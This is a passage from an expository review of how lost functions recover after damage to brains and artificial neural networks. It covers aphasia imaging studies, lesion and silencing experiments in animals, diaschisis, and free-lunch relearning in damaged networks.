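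The other principle, variable neuro-displacement, is named after car engines that shut down some cylinders when the driver doesn't need full power. Active neurons use a lot of energy, so the brain may turn down part of a network during easy tasks and turn it up for hard ones. After a stroke destroys part of the network, the rest can stay turned up permanently.

A patient could benefit from both, but the two principles lead to different predictions. If recovery draws on capacity that the brain normally holds back, the regions that become more active in patients should also become more active in healthy volunteers when the task gets harder. If recovery draws on a different network, some of the regions active in patients may show little activity in healthy people, however hard the task is. The patients may also make different kinds of errors. Timing could also help to separate the two, because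 capacity that the brain already uses for hard tasks could help almost immediately, whereas a network with little experience of the task would need practice.

Some experiments on healthy people support the idea that the brain holds some capacity back. Chang and Lambon Ralph cite one in which researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the left anterior temporal lobe, which helps to process meaning. Activity then rose in the matching area on the right, and its influence on the left area became more excitatory. The volunteers had no time to relearn anything, so the right area must already have been able to respond.

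### What brain scans show about the location of recovered language

Before brain imaging, most neurologists expected the right hemisphere to play an important part in recovery. Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, describe how the early scans divided researchers. In 1995 a German group reported what looked like an expanded role for the right hemisphere in six people who had recovered from Wernicke's aphasia. A second German group soon replied that the best recoveries occurred when the left language areas started working again. Later studies suggested that recovery might also involve left-hemisphere regions with no earlier role in language and general-purpose networks that become active during any demanding task.

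Zahn, Drews and colleagues (2004), in *Recovery of semantic word processing in global aphasia*, chose patients in whom the right hemisphere seemed most likely to have taken over language. All seven had global aphasia at first, after large left-hemisphere strokes, and had regained some comprehension when the researchers scanned them at least six months later. The balance of activity between the hemispheres did not differ significantly from that in healthy people. The most consistent activity was in the left posterior temporal cortex, outside the classic language areas, and in the right posterior parietal cortex. Most of the regions associated with recovery were also active in several of the healthy volunteers.

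Zahn and colleagues concluded that the patients relied mainly on multiple representations of word meaning that existed before the stroke, and less on unrelated areas taking over. They called this "redundancy recovery", but it is closer to degeneracy, since the surviving areas are not exact copies. Their conclusion fits Makin and Krakauer's view that injury strengthens existing capacities. But with only seven patients, the failure to find a difference between the hemispheres is weak evidence that there was none. The researchers also couldn't check whether these patients had used the same regions before their strokes.

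Wilson and Schneck then reviewed the whole literature and found 86 imaging studies published between 1995 and early 2020, with an average of 16 patients each. They appraised 561 analyses from these studies, looking for three problems in particular. First, patients find language tasks hard, and effort and errors change brain activity whether or not the brain has reorganised. Second, many of the tasks did not reliably identify the language areas even in healthy people. Third, analysing a brain scan involves comparing so many points that some will appear to differ by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

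Only 84 of the analyses, or 15 per cent, met Wilson and Schneck's standard for robust methods. Just five of these followed patients over time, although reorganisation is a change over time. Wilson and Schneck drew two firm conclusions from the 84 robust analyses: left-hemisphere language areas are less active in people with aphasia than in healthy people, and patients with more activity there have better language. They found modest and equivocal evidence that patients make extra use of the matching areas in the right hemisphere, and no compelling evidence that patients recruit new left-hemisphere regions or general-purpose networks.

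They acknowledge that their standard involved some judgement, and a result that fails it may still be true. But the review shows that researchers had claimed far more reorganisation than they had demonstrated. Such claims have continued. *Dynamic functional reorganization in post-stroke aphasia* (2026), for example, credits intensive therapy with reorganising language networks at several levels, including through areas in the right hemisphere.

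Schneck and colleagues designed their study to avoid the three problems. They scanned 70 people with aphasia and 45 healthy people on a task whose difficulty adjusted to each person's performance. No region was more active in the patients than in the healthy group. The researchers then used each patient's lesion alone to estimate how well that patient should be able to use language, and tested whether brain activity improved the estimate. Lesions and background factors such as age explained 66.5 per cent of the variation in language scores, and adding activity in three regions raised this to 76.8 per cent.

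Most of the improvement came from the left posterior temporal cortex. Two patients had similar, extensive lesions that spared this area, but one activated it strongly during the task and scored 7.9, while the other barely activated it and scored 1.8. The right posterior temporal cortex made a smaller, separate contribution. Activity in the right frontal lobe did not predict the scores.

Patients with more activity in the right temporal lobe had better language, but as a group the patients had less activity there than healthy people, which one would not expect if the right side had taken on additional work. Schneck and colleagues suggest that the area had lost input from the damaged left side, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. People may also differ in how much the right temporal lobe contributed to their language before the stroke, and those who relied on it more may be better protected.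 With only one scan per patient, researchers cannot tell whether such a difference existed before the stroke or developed during recovery.

### Second strokes and temporary interference

As with the visual cortex of blind people, activity during a task does not prove that a region helps with it. A patient who struggles to name a picture may concentrate harder or try several wrong words, which raises activity unrelated to finding the right one. Damage may also free a region from inhibition, making it more active without doing anything useful. To learn whether recovered language depends on a region, researchers need to know whether language suffers when the region stops working.

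The double-lesion test sometimes occurs naturally. In 1877 the physician Thomas Barlow described a ten-year-old boy who lost his speech, regained it, and then lost it again after damage to the other side of the brain. The autopsy showed lesions in matching places in the two hemispheres. Wilson and Schneck cite later reports of patients who had recovered from aphasia and became aphasic again after a stroke on the right. Doctors have also produced the effect temporarily with the Wada procedure, injecting an anaesthetic into an artery that supplies one hemisphere. In some recovered patients, anaesthetising the right hemisphere brought the aphasia back.

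Chang and Lambon Ralph quote figures from Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues showing that about 5 per cent of patients with a right-hemisphere stroke (5 of 93) had trouble repeating words, compared with 49 per cent (151 of 307) after a left-hemisphere stroke. Because right-hemisphere strokes rarely cause this problem, the relapses suggest that the recovered patients' language had come to depend more on the right hemisphere.

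The best evidence that the right hemisphere can support recovered language comes from a small number of selected patients. Doctors are more likely to publish a case in which a second stroke abolished language than one in which language survived. Barlow's case is also hard to interpret because matching lesions in the lower part of both frontal lobes can abolish voluntary control of the mouth, tongue and throat. The boy may have lost the ability to articulate words rather than language itself.

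Magnetic stimulation lets researchers briefly interfere with a chosen brain region and compare the same person with and without the interference. In *Short-term modulation of the lesioned language network*, Hartwigsen, Stockert and colleagues (2020) tested twelve patients whose strokes had damaged the left temporal and parietal lobes but spared the frontal lobe. Five had recovered completely and seven still had mild problems. The researchers applied inhibitory stimulation to the front or back of the left inferior frontal cortex, or gave a sham treatment, and then asked the patients to judge the sound or meaning of words.

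Stimulating the back part lengthened decisions about sound from about 1.9 to 2.4 seconds but did not slow decisions about meaning. Stimulating the front part did not affect decisions about sound. It slowed decisions about meaning slightly, but the difference from sham treatment was not significant after correction. Error rates did not change. So the recovered patients still depended on left frontal tissue, and each part of it had the same role as in healthy people.

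This experiment gives less direct evidence about the right hemisphere, because the researchers stimulated only the left. The patients whose decisions about word sounds slowed most also showed the largest increase in activity in the right supramarginal gyrus, a part of the parietal lobe. Hartwigsen and colleagues interpret this increase as an attempt to compensate, but it could equally reflect greater effort, since these patients were having the most trouble. Patients with a more intact fibre tract between the right parietal and frontal lobes slowed less, as one would expect if the right hemisphere was helping. This second correlation supports the compensation interpretation somewhat better than the first.

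Some clinicians have tried to suppress the right hemisphere because they think its overactive areas inhibit surviving language tissue on the left. *Taking Sides* (2015) describes a series of small studies by Naeser and colleagues in which inhibitory stimulation of the right frontal cortex improved the language of patients with long-standing aphasia. In *Continuous theta burst stimulation-induced suppression of the right fronto-thalamic-cerebellar circuit accompanies improvement* (2023), Zheng, Xu and colleagues randomised 34 patients in a trial of 15 sessions of inhibitory stimulation over the right posterior temporal cortex, and also reported better language.

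That result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Schneck and colleagues that more activity in the right posterior temporal cortex was associated with better language. The two groups of patients may have differed in how much of the left hemisphere survived. The effects of stimulation also spread through connected regions, so the benefit may not have come from reducing activity in the area under the coil. Until larger trials separate patients by lesion size, neither result justifies a general claim that the right hemisphere helps or hinders recovery.

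### A network with two unequal hemispheres

Chang and Lambon Ralph built an artificial network to show how language could involve both hemispheres in healthy people yet depend mainly on the left hemisphere after a stroke. The network receives the three sounds of a word one at a time and must then repeat them in order. They trained it on 200 words, half common and half rare. They also tested it on 25 invented words to check that it had learned to repeat sounds in general.

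The model has two separate pathways from input to output, one for each hemisphere. Each pathway has two layers of units, and the first layer also receives a copy of its own previous state, which acts as a short-term memory. In the main version, each layer had 60 units on the left and 30 on the right, but the two sides were otherwise alike. Twenty copies of the model with different random starting weights represented different people. After 300,000 word presentations, the copies correctly repeated more than 98 per cent of the real words and more than 96 per cent of the invented ones.

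The difference in size was enough to make the left pathway contribute more to the output than the right. When Chang and Lambon Ralph divided the same total number of units differently, the larger pathway always contributed more, and its units were more active on average. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

To simulate a stroke, they destroyed some of the units in the first layer on one side and added random noise to that layer's connections. They then trained the damaged network on the same words for another 100,000 presentations. During the first 10,000, they restored the responsiveness of the damaged layer's surviving units gradually, to imitate tissue stunned by a stroke. Like David Plaut in his earlier simulations, they treated recovery as relearning.

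Losing half the units on the left reduced accuracy almost to nothing, and retraining restored it only partly. The same proportion of damage on the right reduced accuracy slightly, and the network recovered quickly. Chang and Lambon Ralph repeated the experiment with ten levels of damage. The network could make up for the loss of up to about 35 per cent of the left layer, but beyond that, retraining did not fully restore accuracy. It recovered well from every level of damage on the right, somewhat better than real patients do.

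The right pathway's contribution depended on how much of the left survived. When the network lost 20 per cent of its left layer, the right pathway's output rose early in retraining and then declined as the surviving left units relearned the task. Saur and colleagues had seen a similar sequence in scans of patients with mild aphasia. Left-sided activity was low in the first days, right-sided activity peaked at about two weeks, and the peak later returned to the left. When the network lost 80 per cent of its left layer, the right pathway remained dominant and the network stayed impaired. This could explain why researchers often find right-sided activity in patients with poor language. The activity may result from a large left lesion, and the patients might do even worse without it.

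The simulation also shows that activity can be a misleading sign of recovery. After the network lost half of the left layer, the right pathway's output rose quickly while accuracy barely changed, and most of the improvement came much later. Chang and Lambon Ralph therefore also measured whether words that need similar outputs produce similar patterns of activity within a layer. This measure followed accuracy much more closely.

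| Units lost in the left first layer | Correlation with accuracy, left second layer | Correlation with accuracy, right second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| 50 per cent | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 80 per cent | 0.33 | 0.69 |

With half of the units gone, recovery was still more closely tied to the left pathway, even though the right one produced more output. A researcher who measured only activity would have overestimated the right pathway's role in recovery.

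The main version of the network had no connections between its two sides, so the right pathway's contribution grew without any release from inhibition. Chang and Lambon Ralph also tried versions with cross-connections and let training set their strengths, but not all of these connections became inhibitory. When they allowed only inhibitory connections, training reduced most of them almost to zero. They add that a right hemisphere under lifelong suppression could hardly have learned any useful language, and that they know of direct evidence for such inhibition only in the motor system. These points weaken the case for unmasking in language but do not exclude it, because the real connections between the hemispheres are far more complex than those in the network.

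Chang and Lambon Ralph attribute the incomplete recovery after severe left damage to a lack of capacity on the right, but that may not be the full explanation. Thirty units per layer was also the minimum a single-pathway network needed to support the task. The damaged network received only a third as much retraining as original training, and its right pathway had already settled into doing a smaller share of the work. Longer retraining might have produced a better recovery.

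Sajid and colleagues simulated word repetition with a model that has a preferred system, a less experienced alternative, and a higher level that selects between them. They distinguish relearning the task, which is possible in a partly damaged system, from switching to an alternative, which is necessary when the damage is severe. When they disconnected the preferred system completely, the model switched to the alternative. Partial damage to both systems had a much worse long-term effect, partly because the higher level had difficulty identifying which system would work better. This problem can't arise in Chang and Lambon Ralph's network, because both pathways always contribute to the output and retraining only changes how much each contributes. Neither simulation establishes which arrangement the brain uses.

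### How lesion size and site limit recovery in adults

The tipping point in Chang and Lambon Ralph's network concerns the amount of damage, but in patients the location matters at least as much. Levy and colleagues tried to predict each patient's language score from the lesion and from background factors such as age and education, and measured how much this reduced the squared error compared with guessing the average score for everyone. Background factors alone predicted almost nothing. At one year, using the size of the lesion but not its location reduced the error by 28 per cent, and adding the location increased the reduction to 59 per cent.

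The severity of the aphasia in the first days helps mainly with short-term predictions. Including it raised the share of variation explained from 41 to 64 per cent at one month, but only from 59 to 60 per cent at one year. Two patients who seem equally impaired in hospital can therefore have different prospects if their lesions are in different places. Even the best of these models leaves about 40 per cent of the variation at one year unexplained, and only 74 patients had reached that point.

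Schneck and colleagues report that in their group's longitudinal work, most patients with damage to the left frontal or parietal lobe recovered relatively well. The worst outcomes followed extensive damage to the left temporal and parietal lobes, or destruction of the whole language region on the left. One explanation they offer is that surviving parts of the language network take over the functions of the damaged parts, and that the left temporal cortex has the greatest capacity to do this. If so, a stroke that destroys the left temporal cortex also removes the tissue best able to restore the lost language functions.

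### Strokes around birth and removal of a hemisphere in childhood

*Neuroplasticity of Language Networks in Aphasia* (Kiran and Thompson, 2019) lists age, lesion volume and lesion location among the factors that influence recovery. Age made little difference among Levy and colleagues' adult patients, but it matters much more when the damage occurs before a child has learned to speak.

Newport and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, compared adolescents and young adults who had a stroke around the time of birth, in the left-hemisphere areas that normally process sentences, with their healthy siblings. The two groups understood sentences equally well. In almost all the stroke survivors, sentence processing had developed in the right hemisphere, in frontal and temporal areas that mirror the usual ones on the left. An adult with similar damage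 would probably have lasting aphasia.

In children who had a left-hemisphere stroke as newborns, language developed in the areas most similar to the lost ones, which normally take some part in language early in life. Olulade and colleagues (2020) scanned healthy people as they listened to sentences. The right-hemisphere counterparts of the language areas were significantly active in all of the youngest children, who were four to six years old, but more than 60 per cent of the adults had no significant activity there. Newborns with a left-hemisphere stroke therefore seem to keep and develop the right hemisphere's involvement in language, which declines in most other children. They learn language for the first time with the remaining tissue rather than regaining a lost function.

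The most extreme case is hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy. Moosa and colleagues (2013) followed up 115 children about six years after the operation. Roughly 70 per cent had satisfactory spoken language and about 83 per cent could walk without help, but only about 42 per cent could read satisfactorily. These figures combine operations on the left and the right, so they don't show how often the right hemisphere alone can support language. The children's hemispheres had also been damaged or malformed for months or years before surgery, which gave language time to develop on the healthier side. Children whose remaining hemisphere was also abnormal tended to do worse.

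Early damage has other lasting effects. Newport and colleagues found that the young people with strokes performed worse than their siblings on some tasks that did not involve language. One possible reason is crowding, in which language occupies right-hemisphere tissue that would otherwise have supported other abilities, such as judging spatial relations. Movement also recovers less completely than language. After a hemispherectomy, most children can walk but have little fine control of the fingers on the side of the body opposite the surgery.

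## Functions that were blocked rather than lost

Chang and Lambon Ralph's network gave little support to the idea that one hemisphere suppresses the other's language. There is better evidence for such suppression in vision. In 1966 James Sprague described cats that were blind on one side because of brain damage. They began to respond to objects on that side again after he damaged their brains a second time.

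### A second lesion that brought back visual orienting

Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field. When Sprague removed a large area of visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, the cats stopped reacting to anything in the opposite half, a condition called hemianopia. He then removed the superior colliculus on the other side, one of a pair of midbrain structures that detect objects and turn the eyes and head towards them. According to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, the second operation partly restored the cats' responses on the blind side. Cutting the commissure, a bundle of fibres that joins the two colliculi, also helped.

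Sprague explained this by inhibition. Suppose the lesion is in the left visual cortex, so the cat ignores everything on its right. The left colliculus, which normally turns the cat to the right, is undamaged but no longer receives excitation from the left cortex. The right colliculus still has its cortical input and keeps inhibiting the left one. Without excitation to balance this inhibition, the left colliculus stops responding to visual signals, even though the eyes still send some to it directly. Removing the right colliculus ends the inhibition, so the left one can guide the cat again.

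*Seeing without a Scene* adds that each side of the brain normally inhibits the other, so a lesion on one side makes the intact side more active and strengthens its inhibition of the damaged side. This imbalance may contribute to neglect, in which people with damage to one parietal lobe fail to attend to the opposite side of space. Some clinicians have patched one eye in such patients, hoping to correct the imbalance without surgery.

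Responses to sound and touch are evidence that the colliculus on the damaged side still works. In cats with these lesions, its neurons stop responding to visual stimuli, but the cats still turn towards sounds and touches on the blind side, which also requires the colliculus (*Reversing Hemianopia by Multisensory Training Under Anesthesia*). Researchers have also reversed the blindness without surgery, through training that combines vision with another sense. This is weaker evidence of a block than Sprague's operation, because repeated stimulation could strengthen connections as well as unblock them.

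Later work revised the explanation of where the inhibition comes from. *On the Application of Developmental Cognitive Neuroscience in Educational Environments* attributes it chiefly to fibres that run from the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, to the opposite colliculus through a narrow part of the commissure. Both of Sprague's operations may have worked by cutting these fibres, if removing a colliculus also damages fibres that pass nearby.

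The effect may not extend to primates. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, researchers silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, and neurons in the colliculus on the same side lost their visual responses. If the opposite colliculus had been suppressing them, silencing it as well should have restored their responses, but it did not. This suggests that the neurons stopped responding because they lacked sufficient input without the cortical route, not because they were inhibited. However, the experiment did not fully repeat Sprague's, because the researchers recorded neurons during temporary silencing, while Sprague observed behaviour after permanent damage. Silencing the opposite colliculus might also have left the inhibition in place if it comes from the substantia nigra.

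### A silent route to the diaphragm

A function can also disappear because the remaining route is too weak to produce it, even if nothing is inhibiting that route. Breathing depends on signals that travel from the brainstem down both sides of the spinal cord to the phrenic motoneurons in the neck. The fibres of these motoneurons form the left and right phrenic nerves, each of which drives one half of the diaphragm. Cutting through one half of the cord at the second neck segment (C2) stops the diaphragm from moving on that side.

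In 1895 the physiologist Porter cut through one side of the spinal cord in the neck, which paralysed the diaphragm on that side. When he then severed the phrenic nerve on the other side, the paralysed half started to contract again. As *Changes in respiratory structure and function after traumatic cervical spinal cord injury* explains, commands travel down the uninjured side of the cord and cross to the phrenic motoneurons on the injured side. Physiologists call this recovery the crossed phrenic phenomenon.

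Severing the second nerve disables the half of the diaphragm that was still working. Carbon dioxide then builds up in the blood, oxygen falls, and the brainstem sends stronger breathing commands. Low oxygen, high carbon dioxide and asphyxia can each activate the crossed pathway without a second cut, probably because its connections exist before the injury but are too weak to make the motoneurons fire during quiet breathing. *Reorganization of Respiratory Descending Pathways following Cervical Spinal Partial Section* supports this explanation with magnetic stimulation in rats. In its proposed model, a pulse can activate the crossed pathway an hour after the injury, although some surviving pathways remain inactive when the animal breathes by itself.

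Without such a trigger, recovery is slow and unreliable. Some researchers have seen activity return within a few days of the cut and others within two weeks. *Is Innervation of the Neuromuscular Junction at the Diaphragm Modulated by sGC/cGMP* cites an experiment in which the affected half of the diaphragm showed no activity immediately after the cut or three days later. By the seventh day, activity had returned in only 10 per cent of the animals tested while awake.

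In one experiment on rats, the phrenic nerve on the injured side had recovered to about 20 per cent of the opposite nerve's activity after a week. The researchers then applied the double-lesion test by cutting the other half of the cord at C1. The recovered activity stopped at once, so it had depended on signals from the uninjured side. *Neuroprotective and Neurorestorative Processes after Spinal Cord Injury*, which describes this result, also notes that researchers still disagree about how important the crossed pathway is. Some found little or no activity long after one half of the cord had been completely cut, which suggests that fibres spared by incomplete cuts explain part of the recovery in other experiments.

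The route can still be usable after two months without improvement. *Electrical stimulation of the sciatic nerve restores inspiratory diaphragm function in mice* reports that only one of ten mice had recovered significantly two months after a cut through half of the spinal cord. In the other nine, the signal from the affected half of the diaphragm averaged 0.79 millivolts, compared with 0.73 in mice tested one day after injury and 9.0 on the healthy side. When the researchers stimulated the sciatic nerve, which runs down the leg, bursts of activity in time with breathing returned to the paralysed half.

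After a spinal cord injury, a brief response under stress is evidence of a surviving connection, but it is a poor guide to whether that connection can support normal breathing. In *Rapid and robust restoration of breathing long after spinal cord injury*, the affected side did not recover on its own in rats with one half of the spinal cord cut. About half of the rats showed minimal activity there when researchers briefly blocked the nose, but this response did not predict which rats would later recover with treatment.

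### Skills that survived destruction but not silencing

Breathing is innate, and an animal practises it constantly. A learned skill allows a stricter test because an experimenter can prevent practice after the damage. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own elaborate sequence of paw movements to fill the interval and repeated it very precisely.

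The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex. When training resumed, the rats performed their individual sequences on the first day. Slides by Ölveczky, who took part in the study, show that the lesions significantly affected only one of 11 rats after a ten-day break (*Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, 2015). But a separate group of 11 rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn the task, which 15 intact rats did learn. Kawai and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex helps lower brain regions learn the skill, and that these regions can later perform it without the motor cortex.

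Temporary silencing seemed to show the opposite. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five rats that had mastered the same task. They tested the rats an hour and a half later, for only ten minutes so that the animals would have little chance to adapt. The drug severely disrupted the rats' paw movements, and far fewer trials came within 20 per cent of the target interval. It did more harm than the lesions had, although it directly affected a much smaller volume of tissue.

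In one rat, the lowest dose of muscimol disrupted performance, but when the researchers later destroyed the same rat's motor cortex and waited ten days, it performed as well as before. In five other rats, they used light to activate neurons in the motor cortex when the animal first pressed the lever. The stimulation was too weak to move the paw at rest, but it still disrupted the skill. A sudden rise or fall in the cortex's output was therefore enough to interfere.

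Otchy and colleagues proposed that the lower regions held the skill but could not use it while their input was abnormal. They tested this in zebra finches, whose song circuit researchers understand much better. A brain area called HVC controls the timing of the learned courtship song and receives excitation from another area, Nif. The team destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. The birds did not sing on the first day, but when they resumed two days after surgery, their songs were close to normal.

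Muscimol in Nif, by contrast, made the songs of five birds variable and unstructured, like those of a young bird beginning to learn or an adult without HVC. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes of the injection. To check whether the drug had leaked into HVC, the researchers injected the same dose above Nif, closer to HVC, in five birds, and the songs did not change.

To see what happened before birds normally resume singing, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. The lesion destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif in four of 11 birds, and the main analysis used those four. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, so about 63 per cent of the deficit disappeared in that time. The birds began singing again after an average of 1.3 hours, and some of their first songs were badly degraded.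 The songs were back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third, apart from the usual drift in such recordings.

These four birds sang while they recovered, so practice could have contributed. It is less likely to be the main cause, because the pattern of activity in HVC recovered mostly overnight, and the birds that lost Nif on both sides had normal songs as soon as they resumed singing. Otchy and colleagues suggest that neurons in HVC instead became easier to excite after being unusually quiet, a process called homeostatic regulation. In their simulation, HVC was a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next with some input from Nif. Without that input, activity travelled more slowly and often stopped before the end of the chain. The chain worked again when the simulated neurons lowered their firing thresholds. The birds' songs also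 slowed and broke off early for a time, as the simulation predicted, although other mechanisms could produce the same result.

This evidence is a reason for caution about deletion experiments, including ablations in artificial networks. A loss of performance does not show that the deleted part carried the function, because that part may have supplied a background input that other parts needed to work. Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if a behaviour acutely requires its activity but not any information from it, and "instructive" if it provides information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks.

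The rat result depends on the kind of skill. In Kawai's dissertation, *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production* (2014), rats with motor cortex lesions kept the lever skill but were impaired at making precise movements with a joystick. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* found that mice needed their cortex to start and carry out a reach for a food pellet. Silencing the cortex suddenly could have caused some of that impairment by disrupting activity elsewhere in the brain, but the researchers point out that reaching for a pellet requires a precise target in space. The one rat that Kawai's lesions affected had also been making precise movements to the lever. *A robust role for motor cortex* notes that lesions which leave few lasting deficits in other mammals often cause permanent weakness or paralysis in people.

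### Diaschisis

Neurologists had long known that damage to one part of the brain can stop an intact part from working. Constantin von Monakow described this in 1897 and named it diaschisis in 1902. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*, he regarded the recovery as passive, with functions returning as the diaschisis wears off. This would explain why some stroke patients improve in the first days and weeks regardless of therapy. The recovery of HVC, a songbird brain region, provides one possible mechanism.

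*Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* explains that "diaschisis" originally meant a loss of excitability in a region distant from the damage, but researchers now also apply it to changes in communication between regions. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* notes that diaschisis can appear in chronic as well as recent strokes, and that estimates of its prevalence vary widely with the patients, timing and scanning method. Low activity in an intact region months after a stroke may therefore be a lasting effect, and it does not guarantee that the region will recover.

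### Finger maps after the median nerve was cut

The median nerve carries touch from the palm side of the thumb, index and middle fingers. In experiments published in 1983, Merzenich and colleagues cut this nerve in owl and squirrel monkeys and recorded from the area of cortex it normally activates. *Adult neuroplasticity employs developmental mechanisms* explains that this area lies on the exposed surface of the brain in these species, so the researchers could mark their recording sites on photographs and follow changes over time.

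*Against cortical reorganisation* reports that part of the deprived area immediately began responding to touch on the back of the hand. These inputs must already have reached the area, and the loss of the dominant input probably reduced the inhibition that had kept them silent. Much of the change was visible on the first day, but it was disorderly, with individual neurons responding to large, overlapping patches of skin. Over weeks and months, the patches became smaller and formed an orderly map. Unmasking existing inputs can explain the first stage, but the later refinement requires slower changes in connections.

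The experiment shows how quickly a latent input can appear, but the monkeys did not regain feeling in the skin that the cut nerve had served. That skin remained disconnected, and the cortex began responding to the back of the hand instead.

After surgeons repair a cut nerve in the hand, its fibres grow back without guidance and may reach the wrong fingers. Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, scanned 21 patients with repaired hand nerves and 30 healthy people. The patients' brain maps of the fingers were arranged differently, but on average the responses to different fingers were as distinct as in healthy people. The researchers think that the misdirected fibres probably caused the changes and that the cortical circuitry may have stayed largely stable. They found no credible link between the altered maps and the patients'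 difficulties with touch.

### How to tell a block from a loss

A function that disappears in an animal, or knowledge that disappears in a language model, may only be inhibited. It could then return without relearning, so the most direct test is to remove the suspected block without giving the subject a chance to practise.

A function that does not return may still be intact, because the experimenter may have tried the wrong intervention. Mice whose diaphragm showed almost no recovery in two months still responded to stimulation of a nerve in the leg. Researchers should therefore try several ways of releasing the function and record from the regions that might still support it. They can also prevent practice and test again after a delay, as with the trained rats' ten-day break. The details of the recovered behaviour also help, because a rat that relearned the lever task might find a new sequence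 of movements. The return of its own earlier sequence therefore suggests that the original memory survived.

Comparing temporary and permanent interventions is useful, but recovery after a lesion does not prove that the destroyed area was merely permissive. Monkeys can produce rapid eye movements through either the frontal eye field, an area of the frontal cortex, or the superior colliculus. *Methods matter* explains that destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Because either area can support the behaviour, a property called degeneracy, a lesion of one alone would hide its role. An incomplete lesion can also hide an area's role. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* warns that a spared part of the area may be enough to support some of the behaviour.

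*Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky, 2022) describes a case that looks much more like loss. The striatum, a region below the cortex that helps to control movement, receives input from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. After rats had learned the lever task, silencing the neurons that connect the motor cortex to the striatum did not affect their performance. When the neurons from the thalamus were silenced instead, the rats lost the skill and went back to pressing the lever the way rats ordinarily do. Further training did not restore the skill while this input remained silent. The thalamic input was therefore necessary for both performing and relearning the skill, but the experiment does not show whether the memory was stored in the thalamus, the striatum or the connections between them.

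## Artificial networks that were damaged and trained again

Researchers can choose every training example for an artificial network, which they cannot do for a patient or an animal. They can retrain a damaged network on part of what it had learned, withhold the rest, and test it on both parts. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski did this in 1986 and found that the network also improved on the withheld part. Their work belongs to connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units.

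### Items that recover without practice

Hinton and Sejnowski's network was a toy model of reading that turned a word's letters into features of its meaning. An informal modern version, cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, follows the same procedure. The network has 30 input units for letters, 20 middle units and 30 output units for meaning, and it learns 20 words with random meanings. The program then sets a random half of the weights to zero and retrains the network on 18 of the words. Accuracy on the other two partly returns, even though the retraining never includes them.

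Because the meanings are random, the 18 practised words carry no information about the other two, whereas a student who relearns the French for "cat" might work out "kitten" from it. The improvement on the other two must therefore depend on something that survived from the original training. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, call improvement that depends on the original learning "recovery" and improvement that doesn't "generalization", and argue that earlier explanations had not separated the two adequately. One way to separate them is to train a new network, with no earlier training, on the 18 words alone. Anything it gets right on the other two words is generalization.

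New learning can also damage old knowledge. Hinton and Plaut (1987) studied networks that learned one set of associations, then partly lost it while learning another. Each connection had two weights, a slow one that stored lasting knowledge and a fast one that changed quickly and then faded. When a network was retrained on part of the first set, the fast weights cancelled the changes made to the slow weights since that set was learned, and the whole set came back. The newer associations returned once the fast weights faded. The older associations had therefore been recoverable even while the network was getting them wrong.

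In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1996) considered what such effects could mean for therapy. He damaged different parts of a network that maps the spelling of words to their meanings, then retrained it on some of the words. The network's relearning of these words and its improvement on the others varied considerably with the location of the damage, as recovery from aphasia does.

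In a second simulation, Plaut found that practice on words with meanings atypical of their category improved the unpractised words more than practice on typical ones, although therapists might expect the opposite. One likely reason is that atypical words together cover more of a category's features. "Penguin" and "ostrich" involve swimming and running as well as feathers and beaks, while "robin" and "sparrow" share nearly all their features. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph retrained a damaged model of reading aloud to see whether relearning helps to produce the pattern of errors in surface dyslexia, a reading disorder.

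### The geometry of free-lunch learning

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, explained mathematically why unpractised items recover. They analysed linear networks, in which the output is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Free-lunch learning is their name for the improvement on old associations that a network has not relearned.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose training has set them to (1, 2) and they give correct outputs. The input (1, 0) produces 1, and the input (0.6, 0.8) produces 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Damage then adds 0.5 to each weight, making them (1.5, 2.5). The outputs become 1.5 and 2.9, so the answer to the second input is wrong by 0.7.

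The network then practises only the input (1, 0). The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the second number in this input is zero, so only the first weight changes, returning to 1. This lowers the output for the unpractised input (0.6, 0.8) from 2.9 to 2.6 and reduces its error from 0.7 to 0.4.

To calculate the average effect, let the damage to the two weights be v₁ and v₂, independent random amounts with a mean of zero and the same variance σ². The expected squared error on the unpractised input is:

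before practice: E[(0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂)²] = 0.36σ² + 0.64σ² = σ²

after practice: E[(0.8v₂)²] = 0.64σ²

Practice removes the damage along the direction of the practised input, so the expected squared error on the unpractised input falls by 36 per cent, the square of the cosine of the angle between the two inputs (0.6). If the unpractised input were (0, 1), perpendicular to the practised one, it would use only the second weight and its error would not change.

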